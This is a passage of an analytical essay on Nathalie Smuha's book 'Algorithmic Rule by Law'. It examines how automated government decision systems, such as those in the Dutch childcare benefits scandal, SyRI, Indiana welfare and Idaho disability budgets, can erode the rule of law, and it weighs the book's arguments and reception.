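# Nathalie Smuha's "Algorithmic Rule by Law": how automated government can erode the rule of law

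## What does Smuha mean by the rule of law and by "rule by law"?

In *Algorithmic Rule By Law* (2024), the legal scholar and philosopher Nathalie Smuha argues that when public authorities apply the law through software, the law can keep its outward form but lose much of its power to protect people from the state. She calls this danger algorithmic rule by law, and argues that it can happen and already has in liberal democracies. She does not claim that all automation of government leads to it, and her cases could not show that, because she chose them for the risk they posed.

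Smuha wrote the book at the law faculty of KU Leuven in Belgium and has since moved to the University of Toronto. Cambridge University Press published it online in December 2024, free to read. The copyright page gives 2025 as the year of first publication, so references to Smuha (2025) are to the same book. Many of its cases come from the United States and the United Kingdom, where more information about government software is public, but its legal question concerns the European Union. Smuha asks whether EU law has safeguards that stop this use of software from undermining the rule of law, at a time when several member states are already eroding it by other means. She concludes that the safeguards fall well short. As she notes in the introduction to *Algorithmic Rule By Law*, the EU made its post-pandemic recovery money conditional on national plans for digital transformation, while other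 parts of the EU were trying to hold governments to the rule of law.

### What counts as algorithmic regulation

Smuha uses "algorithmic regulation" to mean public authorities' use of algorithmic systems to inform or take administrative acts. An administrative act is a decision applying the law, such as granting a benefit or refusing a permit. She takes a broad definition from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which all EU states belong. It covers individual decisions and general measures, physical acts that affect people's rights, and failures to act when the authority had a duty to act.

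The phrase "inform or take" covers the software attached to a speed camera whether it issues the fine itself, recommends a fine to an official, or only measures the speed and leaves the rest to a person.

Smuha's definition of algorithmic regulation includes very simple programs. It covers both "knowledge-driven" systems, which follow rules that people wrote in advance, and "data-driven" systems, which derive patterns from data, as machine learning does. Smuha points out that Karen Yeung's well-known definition is narrower and leaves out basic rule-based software. She includes such software because the harm she studies comes from automating decisions at scale, which a crude rule can do as well as a neural network. Many of her cases involve methods that are decades old, so a study limited to "AI" would miss them.

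She also distinguishes three kinds of harm, using a biased tax-fraud detector as an example. A person wrongly flagged because of a migration background suffers individual harm. The people with such a background whom the system screens suffer collective harm, which is the sum of the individual harms. Societal harm, which includes damage to the rule of law, extends even to people the system never affects directly, because everyone has an interest in living under a state that treats people equally and doesn't use its power arbitrarily. The distinction matters legally because a remedy designed for an injured individual may do little about a harm shared by everyone.

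### A list of principles, and what the list is for

In its most general sense, the rule of law means that legal rules bind officials and citizens alike. Legal theorists disagree about what else it requires, and the main division is between formal and substantive conceptions.

A formal (or "thin") conception of the rule of law concerns how law is made and administered, whatever its content. It requires that the legislature follow a valid procedure, that rules be public, clear and reasonably stable, and that an impartial court apply them. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller drew up an influential list of such requirements: rules should be general, public, prospective, intelligible, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and officials should apply them as announced. A substantive (or "thick") conception includes most of these requirements and adds minimum standards for content, usually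 respect for human rights. The British judge Tom Bingham argued for this addition. He thought that a state that persecutes a minority does not observe the rule of law, even if detailed and properly enacted statutes govern every step of the persecution.

In *The Rule of Law*, the book's third chapter, Smuha (2024) takes the substantive side but keeps the formal requirements, because they serve a purpose. Following the legal theorist Martin Krygier, she first asks what the rule of law is for. She answers that it limits public power so that people can hold the state to account and keep their liberty, dignity and agency. Clear public rules serve this purpose because people can plan around them, and courts serve it too. But a government that treats the requirements as a checklist can pick the ones that suit it and use them against that purpose, for example by passing an oppressive law with impeccable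 procedure.

She then takes six principles from EU and Council of Europe sources:

1. Legality: authorities act only where the law authorises them, and apply it in proportion to its aim.
2. Legal certainty: people can find and understand the rules, and can foresee how an authority will apply them.
3. Non-arbitrariness: officials decide impartially and in the public interest, and give reasons that the affected person can follow.
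4. Equality before the law: authorities treat like cases alike and different cases differently, and can justify the distinctions they draw.
5. Judicial review: an independent court can check whether an administrative act complied with the law, including human rights law, and can provide a remedy.
6. Separation of powers: no single branch of the state holds all the power, so parliament, the courts and the public can keep the executive in check.

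Smuha takes most of this from official lists. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, published a nearly identical list in 2011, with human rights as a separate item. The EU put its own version into the Conditionality Regulation of 2020, which lets it withhold money from member states whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. That version includes protection of fundamental rights under judicial protection and has separation of powers as its sixth principle. Using official lists gives Smuha a standard that European governments have already accepted, which is relevant to the formal theorists' objections.

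### Why rules are not enough

Each of the six principles contains tensions. The most important one for software is between fixed rules and discretion, which is an official's freedom to judge how a general rule should apply to a particular case.

A welfare rule might end the claims of people who refuse to cooperate with the agency. If an applicant misses a phone call from her caseworker, the text of the rule doesn't settle whether she has refused to cooperate, and no legislature could list in advance all the reasons why people miss phone calls. A caseworker with some discretion can ask what happened, learn that she was in hospital, and call again.

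Something similar happened in Indiana, where the state launched a plan in 2006 to outsource and automate eligibility checks for several programmes, including food stamps and the health scheme Medicaid. The book's fourth chapter, *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024), takes the case from the writer Virginia Eubanks. The new process treated any departure from its steps, however trivial or accidental, as an active refusal to cooperate, and people lost their claim to benefits as a result. Even missing a caseworker's call was enough, and caseworkers could not easily correct the decision. Legality, as Smuha defines it, includes proportion, so an agency that applies its rule this way breaches the principle even though it follows the rule exactly.

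Indiana also illustrates the case for fixed rules, which is just as real. The state turned to automation after two employees of its welfare agency had committed fraud. Officials who can decide as they like may be corrupt, prejudiced, or inconsistent from one office to the next, and a claimant whose income depends on an official's mood doesn't live under the rule of law either. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this fear central to his account of freedom, and Smuha accepts it. She compares rules and discretion to a marriage that needs constant work, because relying entirely on rules leads to rule by law and relying entirely on discretion leaves no rules at all.

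Vagueness in a statute is often useful. A term like "exceptional circumstances" lets an official deal with a situation the legislature didn't foresee, but anyone who turns the term into code has to decide beforehand what it covers.

### Rule by law, careless or deliberate

Under rule by law, a state uses law as an instrument of power and drops law's protective purpose. Statutes still exist and officials still cite them, but the law no longer restrains the state.

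Smuha thinks this comes about in two ways. One is legalism, the rigid application of the letter of a rule without regard to its purpose or its effect in the case at hand. An agency can become legalistic through zeal or inattention, without anyone intending harm. The other is what scholars call autocratic legalism, in which a government deliberately uses legal means to remove the checks on its own power. Her examples include Poland, where the government that took office in 2015 used statutes to create a disciplinary chamber for judges and lower their retirement age. Such changes tend to come one at a time, each with a legal basis, so opposition is slow to gather.

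Smuha uses "rule by law" for two rather different things. A careless agency follows its rules too literally, while an autocrat rewrites the rules and usually has plenty of discretion. Smuha groups them together because in both cases the law no longer protects people from the state. Her use of the term is therefore broader than the usual one, which contrasts the rule of law with authoritarian government, and a reader who associates "rule by law" only with dictatorship will misread the book.

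Algorithmic rule by law has the same two routes. On the negligent route, a government automates with good intentions but without attention to the risks. Smuha's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which automation spread an already harsh policy against suspected fraud. She adds that the databases and decision software remain after the good intentions are gone, and the next government can change the settings overnight without having to persuade thousands of officials to act differently. Her fourth chapter gives a small Belgian example, though it involves ordinary security cameras. The cameras went up in Antwerp's Jewish neighbourhood in 2015 and 2016 to protect residents from terrorism, and in 2020 the authorities used them to check whether the same residents were obeying the pandemic lockdown.

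On the deliberate route, a government introduces the software to extend its power, and presents it as a gain in efficiency. It could write code that favours its supporters and disadvantages dissidents or minorities, and rely on the system's opacity to hide this. Smuha (2026) suggests two real examples in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, a summary of her book. By her account, the US Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, relied on algorithmic systems to terminate research grants related to equity and diversity, and Hungary intended to use facial recognition to monitor and counter Pride gatherings.

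Smuha covers both examples in one sentence and doesn't describe how either system worked or who made which decision. Her deliberate route requires an illiberal aim, a pretence of efficiency, and opacity that helps the government get its way. A government that openly announced an illiberal aim would meet the first condition but perhaps not the other two. The Hungarian example, as she words it, is also a plan, so it can't show what such a system did to anyone. The two examples illustrate the kind of thing she fears, but they are thin evidence that the deliberate route has already been taken, compared with the Dutch case for the negligent route.

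### Injustice, or a failure of the rule of law?

Suppose a benefits agency has a harsh but clear repayment rule, which the legislature properly enacted and published in advance. The agency applies it identically to everyone, and a court can confirm that it did. The rule then ruins a family that made an innocent mistake on a form. A defender of the formal conception can agree that this is dreadful and still deny that the rule of law has failed, because the agency followed the law, even though the law was bad.

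Smuha quotes Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher most closely associated with this view, who argued that if the rule of law means the rule of good law, then explaining it requires a complete social philosophy, and the term has no useful function of its own. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, has the related worry that once the concept includes substantive requirements, everyone will push to add their favourite political ideal.

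Smuha acknowledges in a footnote that the contrast between rule of law and rule by law is meaningful only to people who hold a substantive conception of the rule of law. If Raz is right to reject that conception, the "rule by law" in her title is no longer a distinct concept.

Much of Smuha's case would hold even under a formal view of the rule of law. Fuller's formal list requires officials to apply the rules as announced, so software that misstates a statute fails the formal test. A secret scoring rule that nobody could have planned around also fails, as does a decision whose basis no court can examine. The main disagreement is over legalism, where the agency applies a valid rule accurately and the result is cruel. The Venice Commission supports her on this point. Its 2021 opinion on the Dutch scandal treated substantively unfair or oppressive decisions as violations of the rule of law,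 and found that several Dutch authorities had made such decisions.

She gives Raz two answers. The first is that we don't have to choose between bare procedure and an unlimited theory of justice. A liberal democracy can set human rights and the democratic process as the only minimum standards beyond procedure, without inviting every citizen to reject whichever laws they find unjust. This is reasonable, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Raz, who could ask why the rule of law should include these two ideals and not others, and why human rights can't simply be treated as a separate ideal.

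Her second answer is legal, and it is the better one for her purposes. In the EU the rule of law is a binding obligation under the founding treaty, and EU legislation defines it in substantive terms. Member states have also accepted human rights charters and the principle of proportionality. So even bare legality, the most formal principle on the list, requires a European agency to respect those rights and avoid excessive measures. The harsh repayment rule in the example may then be unlawful as well as unjust, and a formalist has to care about that. This gives her a fair standard for judging European governments, because they agreed to it. It doesn't refute Raz's point about concepts, since a treaty can adopt a term that philosophers think is muddled.

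The second answer applies only where the treaties do. Smuha says that her framework carries over to other countries because it rests on the underlying value and doesn't need the EU's wording. But the United States is in neither the EU nor the Council of Europe, so for the grant terminations she would have to rely on American law or return to her first answer, to which Raz still has a reply.

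## How can turning law into code weaken its protection, and how has the argument been received?

Belgium's migration law lets people who are already in the country apply there for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. Smuha uses this rule to explain what happens when someone turns a statute into software. Her example is a hypothetical system that would recommend to officials which applicants qualify.

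### From an open term to a mass decision

The legislature deliberately left "exceptional circumstances" undefined so that officials could take account of hardships it hadn't foreseen. Officials may interpret the term in different ways, as long as their reading fits the law's purpose and doesn't conflict with other legal norms. Smuha follows the regulation scholar Julia Black, who argues that any general rule leaves out some features of the cases it will govern and therefore needs a "sympathetic interpreter" to read it in light of its aim.

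A program can't search an application for exceptional circumstances. It needs recorded facts that it can compare or count, so its developers have to choose proxies, which are measurable facts that stand in for what the statute is about. For a claim about danger at home, a proxy might be the number of casualties in the applicant's region. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this kind of substitution in 2021, in a German asylum case that involved no software. The authority had refused protection based only on the ratio of casualties to population, without fully assessing the applicant's situation. The court warned that systematic use of a single number like this was likely to make authorities turn away people who genuinely needed protection. Smuha doubts that more numbers would solve the problem, because they may make the decision look more exact while still describing a region or a group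 rather than the applicant.

Once the developers have chosen an interpretation of the law, the program covers only the circumstances they thought of or wanted to include. It applies that interpretation until somebody rewrites the code, whereas officials who apply the statute by hand can revise their reading when a case doesn't fit.

Because the program runs on every file, a mistake in it reaches everyone it covers, while one official's mistaken reading harms only the people whose cases that official handles. In Sweden, a flaw in a system that checked whether unemployed people still qualified for benefits wrongly stopped payments to about 70,000 of them. That flaw was a bug, but a bad interpretation of a statute would spread the same way.

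An agency could do most of this on paper, since a circular telling officials which circumstances count as exceptional also fixes an interpretation in advance and applies it to everyone. But an official using a circular can still see that someone has a good case it doesn't mention, and act on it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far the software lets officials do the same.

### Written rules and learned patterns

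In a knowledge-driven version of the Belgian system, people would write out the criteria. If the authority published them, outsiders could in principle read them and object.

A data-driven version might have no such list. Its developers could train it on past applications and their outcomes, and it would find a pattern that separates successful applicants from the others. The important choices would then be which past cases to use, how to label them and what the system should optimise. If officials had long overlooked some kind of hardship, the pattern would probably leave it out too.

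Data-driven systems have the advantage that new data can change their results without anyone redrafting the rules. Smuha thinks this replaces one problem with another. An applicant can't plan around a rule that shifts with the data, or easily tell in advance which group the system will put her in. Her entitlement also depends on how closely she resembles other people, possibly in ways unrelated to the statute. An ill person's healthcare benefits should depend on her own needs, not those of people an algorithm found similar.

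Idaho used a statistical formula to set benefit budgets for disabled adults. Some had their budgets cut despite their medical needs, and their class action exposed the formula's defects. Smuha takes the details from the legal scholar David Restrepo Amariles. The formula was a regression, which adds or subtracts a sum for each fact recorded about a person. Someone recorded as having "other neurological impairment(s)" got a self-directed budget $8,095 smaller than someone with an otherwise identical record. Needing total support with laundry reduced that budget by $4,201, and needing help with feeding reduced it by $5,715.

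The likely cause was multicollinearity. When several recorded needs tend to occur together, a regression can't reliably separate their effects, and it may assign one need too large a positive sum and another a negative sum that offsets it. The totals can look reasonable on average even when the individual entries make no sense. Smuha treats the case as one in which translation into code lost a human assessor's understanding that more impairment calls for more help. That is true, but a statistician who read down the list of plus and minus signs would probably have caught the error too. The Idaho case shows that a meaningless number can determine what a disabled person gets. It is weaker evidence that statistical methods can't do the job, because the state could have checked the model before using it.

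### Five features that feed each other

Smuha draws five features of algorithmic rule by law from her cases. They are easiest to follow in the order the Belgian authority would encounter them if it bought the system.

Managers would probably start by treating the conversion of law into code as a technical project, with targets for speed and cost. This is the *primacy of techno-rationality*, in which efficiency and procedure take priority over rights and justice, and a choice between legal interpretations is treated as a calculation. In Indiana, targets for quick decisions gave call-centre workers a reason to close cases early. They could meet the deadline by denying an application and telling the applicant to reapply, and the applicant then had to wait another 30 or 60 days.

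If turning law into code is treated as a technical job, it goes to technical people. *Supremacy of coders* means that the people who design the system decide what "exceptional" covers, although they may lack an official's training and may not have to follow the professional rules that officials do. Authorities often hire a company because they lack the expertise to build the system themselves, which also limits how well they can check the company's work.

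When officials handle individual cases, the result is the *automation of legalism*. The program applies the coded reading of the law whatever the circumstances, and officials lose the discretion to correct it. Smuha argues that this happens even where the software only makes recommendations, because officials have targets to meet and often have to justify any departure to a superior. Her best evidence comes from interviews with Berlin police about KrimPro, which predicts where burglaries and other crimes will occur. Officers risked blame if they rejected a prediction and a burglary followed, but not if they sent extra units unnecessarily.

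But Smuha also reports that the researchers found Dutch police officers had a more collaborative relationship with their system. The researchers attributed the difference to social norms, not to the technology. This suggests that an authority could keep the software and still avoid much of the legalism if it stopped penalising officials for using their judgment.

Because of the *deficit of accountability*, an applicant whom the Belgian system turned down could not easily find out who decided that her situation wasn't exceptional. The official didn't make that choice and may not know that anyone did, and a court or parliament would have trouble identifying it from the outcome. Belgium already has an example in OASIS, a tool for detecting social security fraud. Elise Degrave, a law professor specialising in public information law, repeatedly asked for documents explaining it and got none. The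 London borough of Hackney refused to release the operating manuals of a system for identifying children at risk, citing the developer's commercial interests.

*Systemic vulnerability* comes from having the infrastructure in place. A later minister who wanted to grant fewer permits could have the coded definition narrowed in an afternoon. The other four features make this easier, because the change would look like a technical update, a few coders could make it, officials couldn't soften its effects, and outsiders might never learn of it.

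US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a change of this sort to a tool that helped officials decide whether to detain immigrants. Under President Obama, officials typically detained only people who had been caught crossing the border illegally or had a serious criminal record, and released the others on bond. After President Trump ordered an end to this practice, ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release for anyone.

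Smuha concedes that the executive order already told officials to detain people, so it is hard to say how much the change to the software added. The case shows how fast a government can alter such a tool and how completely the change reaches its staff. But the policy was public, so the case doesn't show a hidden change, which would be more worrying. Belgium expanded the use of its number-plate cameras more slowly. The government installed them after the terrorist attacks of 2016 to catch terrorists and other criminals. It has since used them to find the cars of people with unpaid traffic fines and, under a 2022 law, unpaid taxes or alimony.

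### Why blame the coders?

Some scholars call government through such systems "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. Smuha rejects the term because it wrongly suggests that the software holds power, when the power belongs to the coders and, she adds, whoever pays their salaries. In her 2026 summary, she refers to a "rule of coders" instead of a "rule of code". The wording matters for responsibility because a minister who blames the algorithm is hiding a decision that somebody made.

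"Supremacy" still seems too strong for some of her cases. ICE's developers carried out a president's policy, so the power lay with the government giving the instructions. In Idaho, probably nobody wanted a neurological impairment to lower a budget, and nobody seems to have exercised much judgment about it. Her remark about who pays the coders is more accurate than the label.

### The case for automation, and her replies

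Automation, like fixed rules, appeals because officials left to their own judgment may be inconsistent or corrupt. A central program applies the same interpretation of an open-ended rule to everyone, and an official who wants to favour a friend has to override it and perhaps give a written reason. Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat go further in *Personalized Law* (2021), arguing that technology could tailor legal rules to individuals. General rules put people in broad categories that fit some of them badly. A system with enough data might draw finer distinctions than a statute or an official could, and so treat people more equally in substance.

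Smuha accepts that automation could bring such benefits in theory, but replies that it stops officials from departing from the code, which helps only if the code is lawful. Automation also moves discretion from many officials to a few developers, so anyone who corrupts the design can corrupt every decision at once.

Smuha's example on consistency is Poland, where employment offices used a system to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. The government introduced it partly to end differences between local offices. Officials asked standard questions and entered the answers, and the system assigned a profile. But the Polish NGO Panoptykon found that the share of people assigned to Profile II still ranged from 33% to 96% between offices. The system treated people in Profile III as lost cases and shut them out of the job programmes, and their share ranged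 from 4% to 33%.

Those percentages alone aren't enough to support the argument. Unemployed people in a poor rural district differ from those in a big city, so even a perfectly consistent system would produce different shares, and the figures don't show how large the gaps were before. Panoptykon's interviews are better evidence. Officials were short of time and explained the questions in different ways, and the people answering understood them differently. The form's question about what made it hard for someone to take up work had no answer option for homelessness. One counsellor would record it as "too much competition" or as a health restriction, depending on the person. Another suggestion was to get the person into Profile III whatever the score.

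So the program was consistent only in how it handled what officials typed into it. The interviews also complicate Smuha's account, because these officials hadn't lost their discretion. They used it secretly, so nobody could review it, and not always to the benefit of the person they were serving. Poland later scrapped the system.

Better programming would fix some of this, and adding "homeless" to a menu is easy, but Smuha replies that another entry will always be missing. One could also object that the legislature or the courts should keep the law up to date. Smuha agrees that officials mustn't contradict a statute. But applying it sensibly to an unusual case doesn't contradict it, and a court can step in only after the harm is done.

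Smuha argues that data can reveal finer differences between people but can't settle whether the law may treat them differently because of those differences. The data may also cover some people more fully than others. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a system that flagged families for child neglect investigations used records of parents' mental health treatment at Medicaid-funded clinics, which have to report to the state. Private clinics don't, so a parent who could afford one could get the same treatment without it counting against her. Personalised rules also make unequal treatment harder to detect, because people can't easily compare the method applied to them with the one applied to others.

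Researchers who examined Allegheny's data found that the algorithm alone produced larger racial disparities than the county's workers did. Resolving this dispute requires such comparisons between software and the people it would replace, but most of the cases in the chapter lack one.

### How new is the problem?

Smuha says repeatedly that bureaucracies can be legalistic without computers, and that software makes the problem worse. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, give a reason not to claim more than this. They discuss three legal theorists, including Mireille Hildebrandt, on whom Smuha also draws, and William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law". Ződi and Bódig agree that the law is changing in important ways, but caution against exaggerating how conceptually new the change is. They expect the balance between different ways of controlling behaviour to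 shift, but don't expect code to replace law.

They write about technology that makes breaking a rule impossible or nearly so, such as a golf cart that can't leave its permitted path. They expressly exclude automated legal decisions, so they aren't answering Smuha. But their caution also applies to her claim that code can leave officials technically unable to depart from a rule. The Berlin police could have rejected the predictions, at some risk to their reputations, and the Polish counsellors found ways around the form.

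### Reviews and a prize nomination

Ola Al Khatib, a doctoral candidate at Utrecht University, reviewed the book in 2025 for the *Review of European Administrative Law*. Cambridge University Press's page for the book quotes one sentence from the review, chosen for its praise. In it, Al Khatib calls the book "a page turner" on why EU legislation needs improvement even after the AI Act, and recommends it to specialists in public law or technology regulation who want to broaden their horizons.

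In March 2026, the *Progressive Post*, a magazine of the social democratic think tank FEPS, published a review of the book that contains no criticism. The reviewer thinks the book is especially relevant to Social Democrats, who want capable public institutions and increasingly hear that digitalisation is the way to get them. The reviewer also warns that such erosion can occur in countries with the best democratic scores, such as the Netherlands and the Nordic countries. But the reviewer attributes to Smuha the thesis that reliance on algorithms "is actively eroding" the rule of law. Smuha makes the weaker claim that it can do so and sometimes has, although her subtitle, *How Algorithmic Regulation in the Public Sector Erodes the Rule of Law*, suggests the stronger one.

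The book was one of five nominees for the 2026 Book Prize of the International Society of Public Law (ICON•S). According to the society's *Book Prize* page, the award went to Rohit De and Ornit Shani for *Assembling India's Constitution*, and the page lists no special mention for that year.

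## What do the Dutch welfare cases and the court challenges show?

Smuha used three criteria to pick the cases in her fourth chapter. A public authority in a liberal democracy had to be using each system, the cases had to come from different parts of the public sector, and some information about each system's use and effects had to be available. She deliberately chose systems that put the rule of law at risk, without claiming that all systems do.

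Cases chosen this way can show that the harm happens in democracies, since one solid example is enough. A detailed record can also show how it happens. But the cases can't show how common the harm is, or whether the average automated government system does worse than the officials it replaced.

The need for available information skews the sample further, in an unclear direction. The public often learns about government software from lawsuits or parliamentary investigations, and few people sue over a system that works. But the chapter also can't include bad systems that authorities keep secret, and Smuha notes that many EU countries have hardly any research on the effects of government software.

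The Dutch cases are unusually well documented. Parliament investigated one system, a court examined the law behind another, and journalists analyzed a third in detail.

### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a criminal scheme had been defrauding the state of benefit payments for years. Blokker's *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* describes intense media coverage of what became known as the "Fraud of Bulgarians". From then on, the tax authority, which also pays out benefits, was stricter about fraud, including in the childcare allowance, a means-tested payment to parents.

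The authority paid nearly every applicant an advance on the allowance after minimal checks and worked out later whether the parent had received too much. Under a law in force since 2005, a parent who had been overpaid owed "the entire amount of the recovery". The authority read this as "all or nothing", so a parent who couldn't prove how many hours of childcare she had used, or that she had paid her own share of the cost, had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if she had acted in good faith.

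Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The allowance covers 80% (€8,000) and the parents pay the other €2,000, but when the authority checks, they can document only €1,500 of their share. Under a proportionate approach, the authority would accept €9,500 of the costs, reduce the allowance to 80% of that (€7,600), and recover €400. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the parents must repay the full €8,000, twenty times as much, because of €500 in missing receipts.

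The wording quoted above doesn't obviously require this. It makes the parent liable for everything the authority may recover, but doesn't state that a gap in the paperwork makes the whole year's allowance recoverable.

The authority chose which applications to examine using a data-driven system trained on past applications marked as correct or incorrect. Citizenship was one of its many indicators, and the system singled out applicants of foreign origin for detailed scrutiny. Blokker mentions another indicator, the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre.

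Repayment demands could run to tens of thousands of euros. Many families fell into serious financial hardship, and in some cases the authorities took children away from parents who couldn't afford to look after them.

In its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee criticised the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. In the committee's view, the courts had neglected their duty to protect individual citizens and had helped to keep up a ruthless application of the law that went "over and above what was prescribed by law".

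The speaker of the lower house then asked the Venice Commission for an opinion, which it gave in October 2021. The commission particularly criticized the tax authority for refusing to consider whether its demands were proportionate. It also deplored the courts' failure to consider this. The courts had pointed out that the legislature had excluded such a test. But the commission's overall verdict on the country was fairly mild. According to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), the failings were serious and systemic and involved all branches of government, but the mechanisms of the rule of law eventually worked.

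According to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2021), the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, did not take proportionality into account until 2019, after years of strict application of the law. It did so by reinterpreting the law, which suggests that the harsh reading had never been the only one available. About a year and a half later, the scandal brought down Mark Rutte's government.

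The state is still paying compensation. More than 69,000 people applied for recognition as victims, and the recovery agency had assessed their applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Not all of them turned out to be victims. The average payment to a recognised parent was about €40,400, according to figures that the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate, published in March 2026. Around 60% received the minimum of €30,000. Total compensation under the main schemes had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Dividing that total by the average payment gives a rough estimate of 42,000 recognised parents. Because of the flat minimum, the payments are a poor guide to what each family lost.

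### What the algorithm added

The repayment rule determined how much someone had to repay after a mistake, which in the example above was €8,000 instead of €400. The risk system affected whom the authority checked for mistakes.

If the authority had kept the system but recovered only what parents couldn't justify, a missing receipt would rarely have ruined anyone. Parents of foreign origin would still have faced more checks than others, which is a serious wrong. If it had instead kept the all-or-nothing rule and let officials pick the files by hand, the families they caught would have owed just as much, although there might have been fewer of them. Smuha acknowledges that officials could have discriminated too.

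According to Smuha, the software let the authority investigate far more people at lower cost, made the problem harder to notice because it was opaque, and ruled out a sound proportionality assessment in individual cases. It plausibly did increase the number of investigations, but Smuha doesn't say how many repayment demands began with a flag from the system. The opacity mattered particularly for the discrimination, because a parent who received a repayment demand couldn't see why the authority had picked her file.

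The last of the three effects seems overstated. The system selected applications for scrutiny, so a person could still have asked whether a demand for a full year's allowance was reasonable. The Venice Commission complained that the authority refused to ask. The judges had no risk score that set how much a family should repay, and for years they didn't ask either. The scandal is therefore stronger evidence of legalism among people, which the software then helped to spread, than of the automation of legalism. Smuha's 2026 summary is closer to this view.

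The all-or-nothing policy may also have shaped the software. If officials used that standard to label past applications, innocent gaps in paperwork would have counted as examples of what the software should flag.

### SyRI

The Dutch tax authority ran its own risk system for childcare allowances. This was separate from SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), a Dutch fraud detection tool that several public bodies could use together. People often confuse the two. Blokker, for example, presents the childcare scandal as an application of SyRI.

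The best description of SyRI is in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that struck down the rules behind it. Municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies, the immigration service and labour inspectors could form an alliance and ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. The law let them combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, debts, benefits, education, pensions and health insurance status. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data the list left out.

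Each project had two phases. First, a separate agency merged the files, replaced names and other identifying details with codes, and compared the data with a risk model. The model assigned points for each indicator of possible fraud. Less probable indicators were worth more points, and anyone who scored below a fixed cut-off was excluded. The agency restored the names of those who remained and passed their data on. In the second phase, analysts at the labour inspectorate examined these cases and decided which deserved a "risk report", which could stay on a register for two years. A risk report meant that someone was worth investigating, but it couldn't be the sole basis for a penalty.

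The state kept the indicators and the model secret because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The few examples that became public included a person on benefits whose bank balance had grown exponentially within a year, and a person with several lock-up garages who had registered a number of vehicles in a short time. Nobody had to tell residents individually that a project had used their data or that they were the subject of a risk report.

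Civil liberties groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI rules breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem, that the state should use new technology against it, and that risk profiles weren't unlawful in themselves. But it found that the rules didn't strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting people's privacy, and it gave two main reasons.

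One problem was secrecy. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but the court couldn't check this because the state hadn't disclosed the model. Residents also couldn't effectively contest a risk report without knowing what had led to it. The court added that the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and saw a risk that the system would make connections based on low income or an immigrant background. The analysts' review in the second phase wasn't a sufficient safeguard, because how they made the final selection was also secret.

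The other reason was the amount of data combined with weak checks on its use. Each participating body judged for itself whether its files were necessary. Nobody independent reviewed in advance whether the project as a whole went too far.

The court found that nobody could tell whether SyRI's safeguards prevented discrimination, but it didn't find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also didn't decide whether SyRI had violated the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and it left in place the general legal basis on which the bodies involved share data. The rules failed the court's review even though it assumed that SyRI wasn't using deep learning or data mining.

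Who was allowed to sue over SyRI may matter as much to Smuha's argument as the ruling itself. The court admitted the claims of several organisations but declared those of two private individuals inadmissible. Smuha worries that courts usually review the decision made about one person and leave the faulty system running. The organisations avoided this problem because Dutch law allows interest groups to sue on behalf of those they represent, and because they challenged the legislation itself. An individual appealing against a benefit decision would have had a much narrower case.

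According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, the SyRI ruling prompted the Dutch employment agency to begin reviewing its fraud systems and many municipal councils to start questioning the legality of similar local systems.

However, SyRI plays only a small part in Smuha's book. The list of examples at the front, *Illustrations of Algorithmic Regulation* (Smuha, 2024), gives two page numbers for it, both in the fifth chapter, on EU law. She doesn't discuss it in the fourth chapter, where she builds her theory of harm. The judgment supports what she writes there about secrecy and review, but she didn't derive the theory from it.

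Her fourth chapter includes a more extreme case of secrecy. Poland's tax administration uses a system called STIR to detect suspicious bank activity, and can freeze a company's accounts based on the results. Under the law that introduced STIR, anyone who discloses the algorithm or its risk indicators without authorisation can go to prison for up to five years. Smuha accepts that a government can't publish information that would show people how to evade tax, but doubts that Poland has struck the right balance. Several companies went to court over frozen accounts, but they couldn't challenge the results themselves because they didn't know how the system worked.

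### A spreadsheet in 158 municipalities

About 158 Dutch municipalities looked for welfare fraud with what was essentially an elaborate Excel sheet. It scored people on characteristics that supposedly indicated fraud, such as working as a taxi driver or hairdresser, living in a low-income area, or having little education. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the scoring system and rebuilt it. The reporters found no statistical evidence behind the variables and called them a collection of past prejudices. They also found hidden fields for marking a person as "native" or "foreigner". Smuha takes these fields as a sign that municipalities might once have profiled people by nationality, though the evidence doesn't establish that they did.

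In 2020 the social affairs ministry urged municipalities to stop using the spreadsheet because it breached the GDPR. Some were still using it in 2022.

Anyone who could open the file could read its rules, and a civil servant could have questioned the line about hairdressers from the start. So the difficulty of understanding machine learning can't explain why the scoring lasted so long. The municipalities had an easy way to decide whom to investigate, and the people they investigated couldn't see the list. This is Smuha's best evidence for including basic software in her definition of algorithmic regulation. It is weaker evidence of how much damage was done, since she doesn't say how many people were investigated or lost benefits.

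### Who has to prove bias?

In the SyRI case, the missing information counted against the state. In the UK, two courts disagreed about how to treat a similar gap.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over a pilot project that used facial recognition in public places. British public authorities must by law consider how their actions may affect equality, and Bridges argued that the police had failed to consider that the software might wrongly match women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others.

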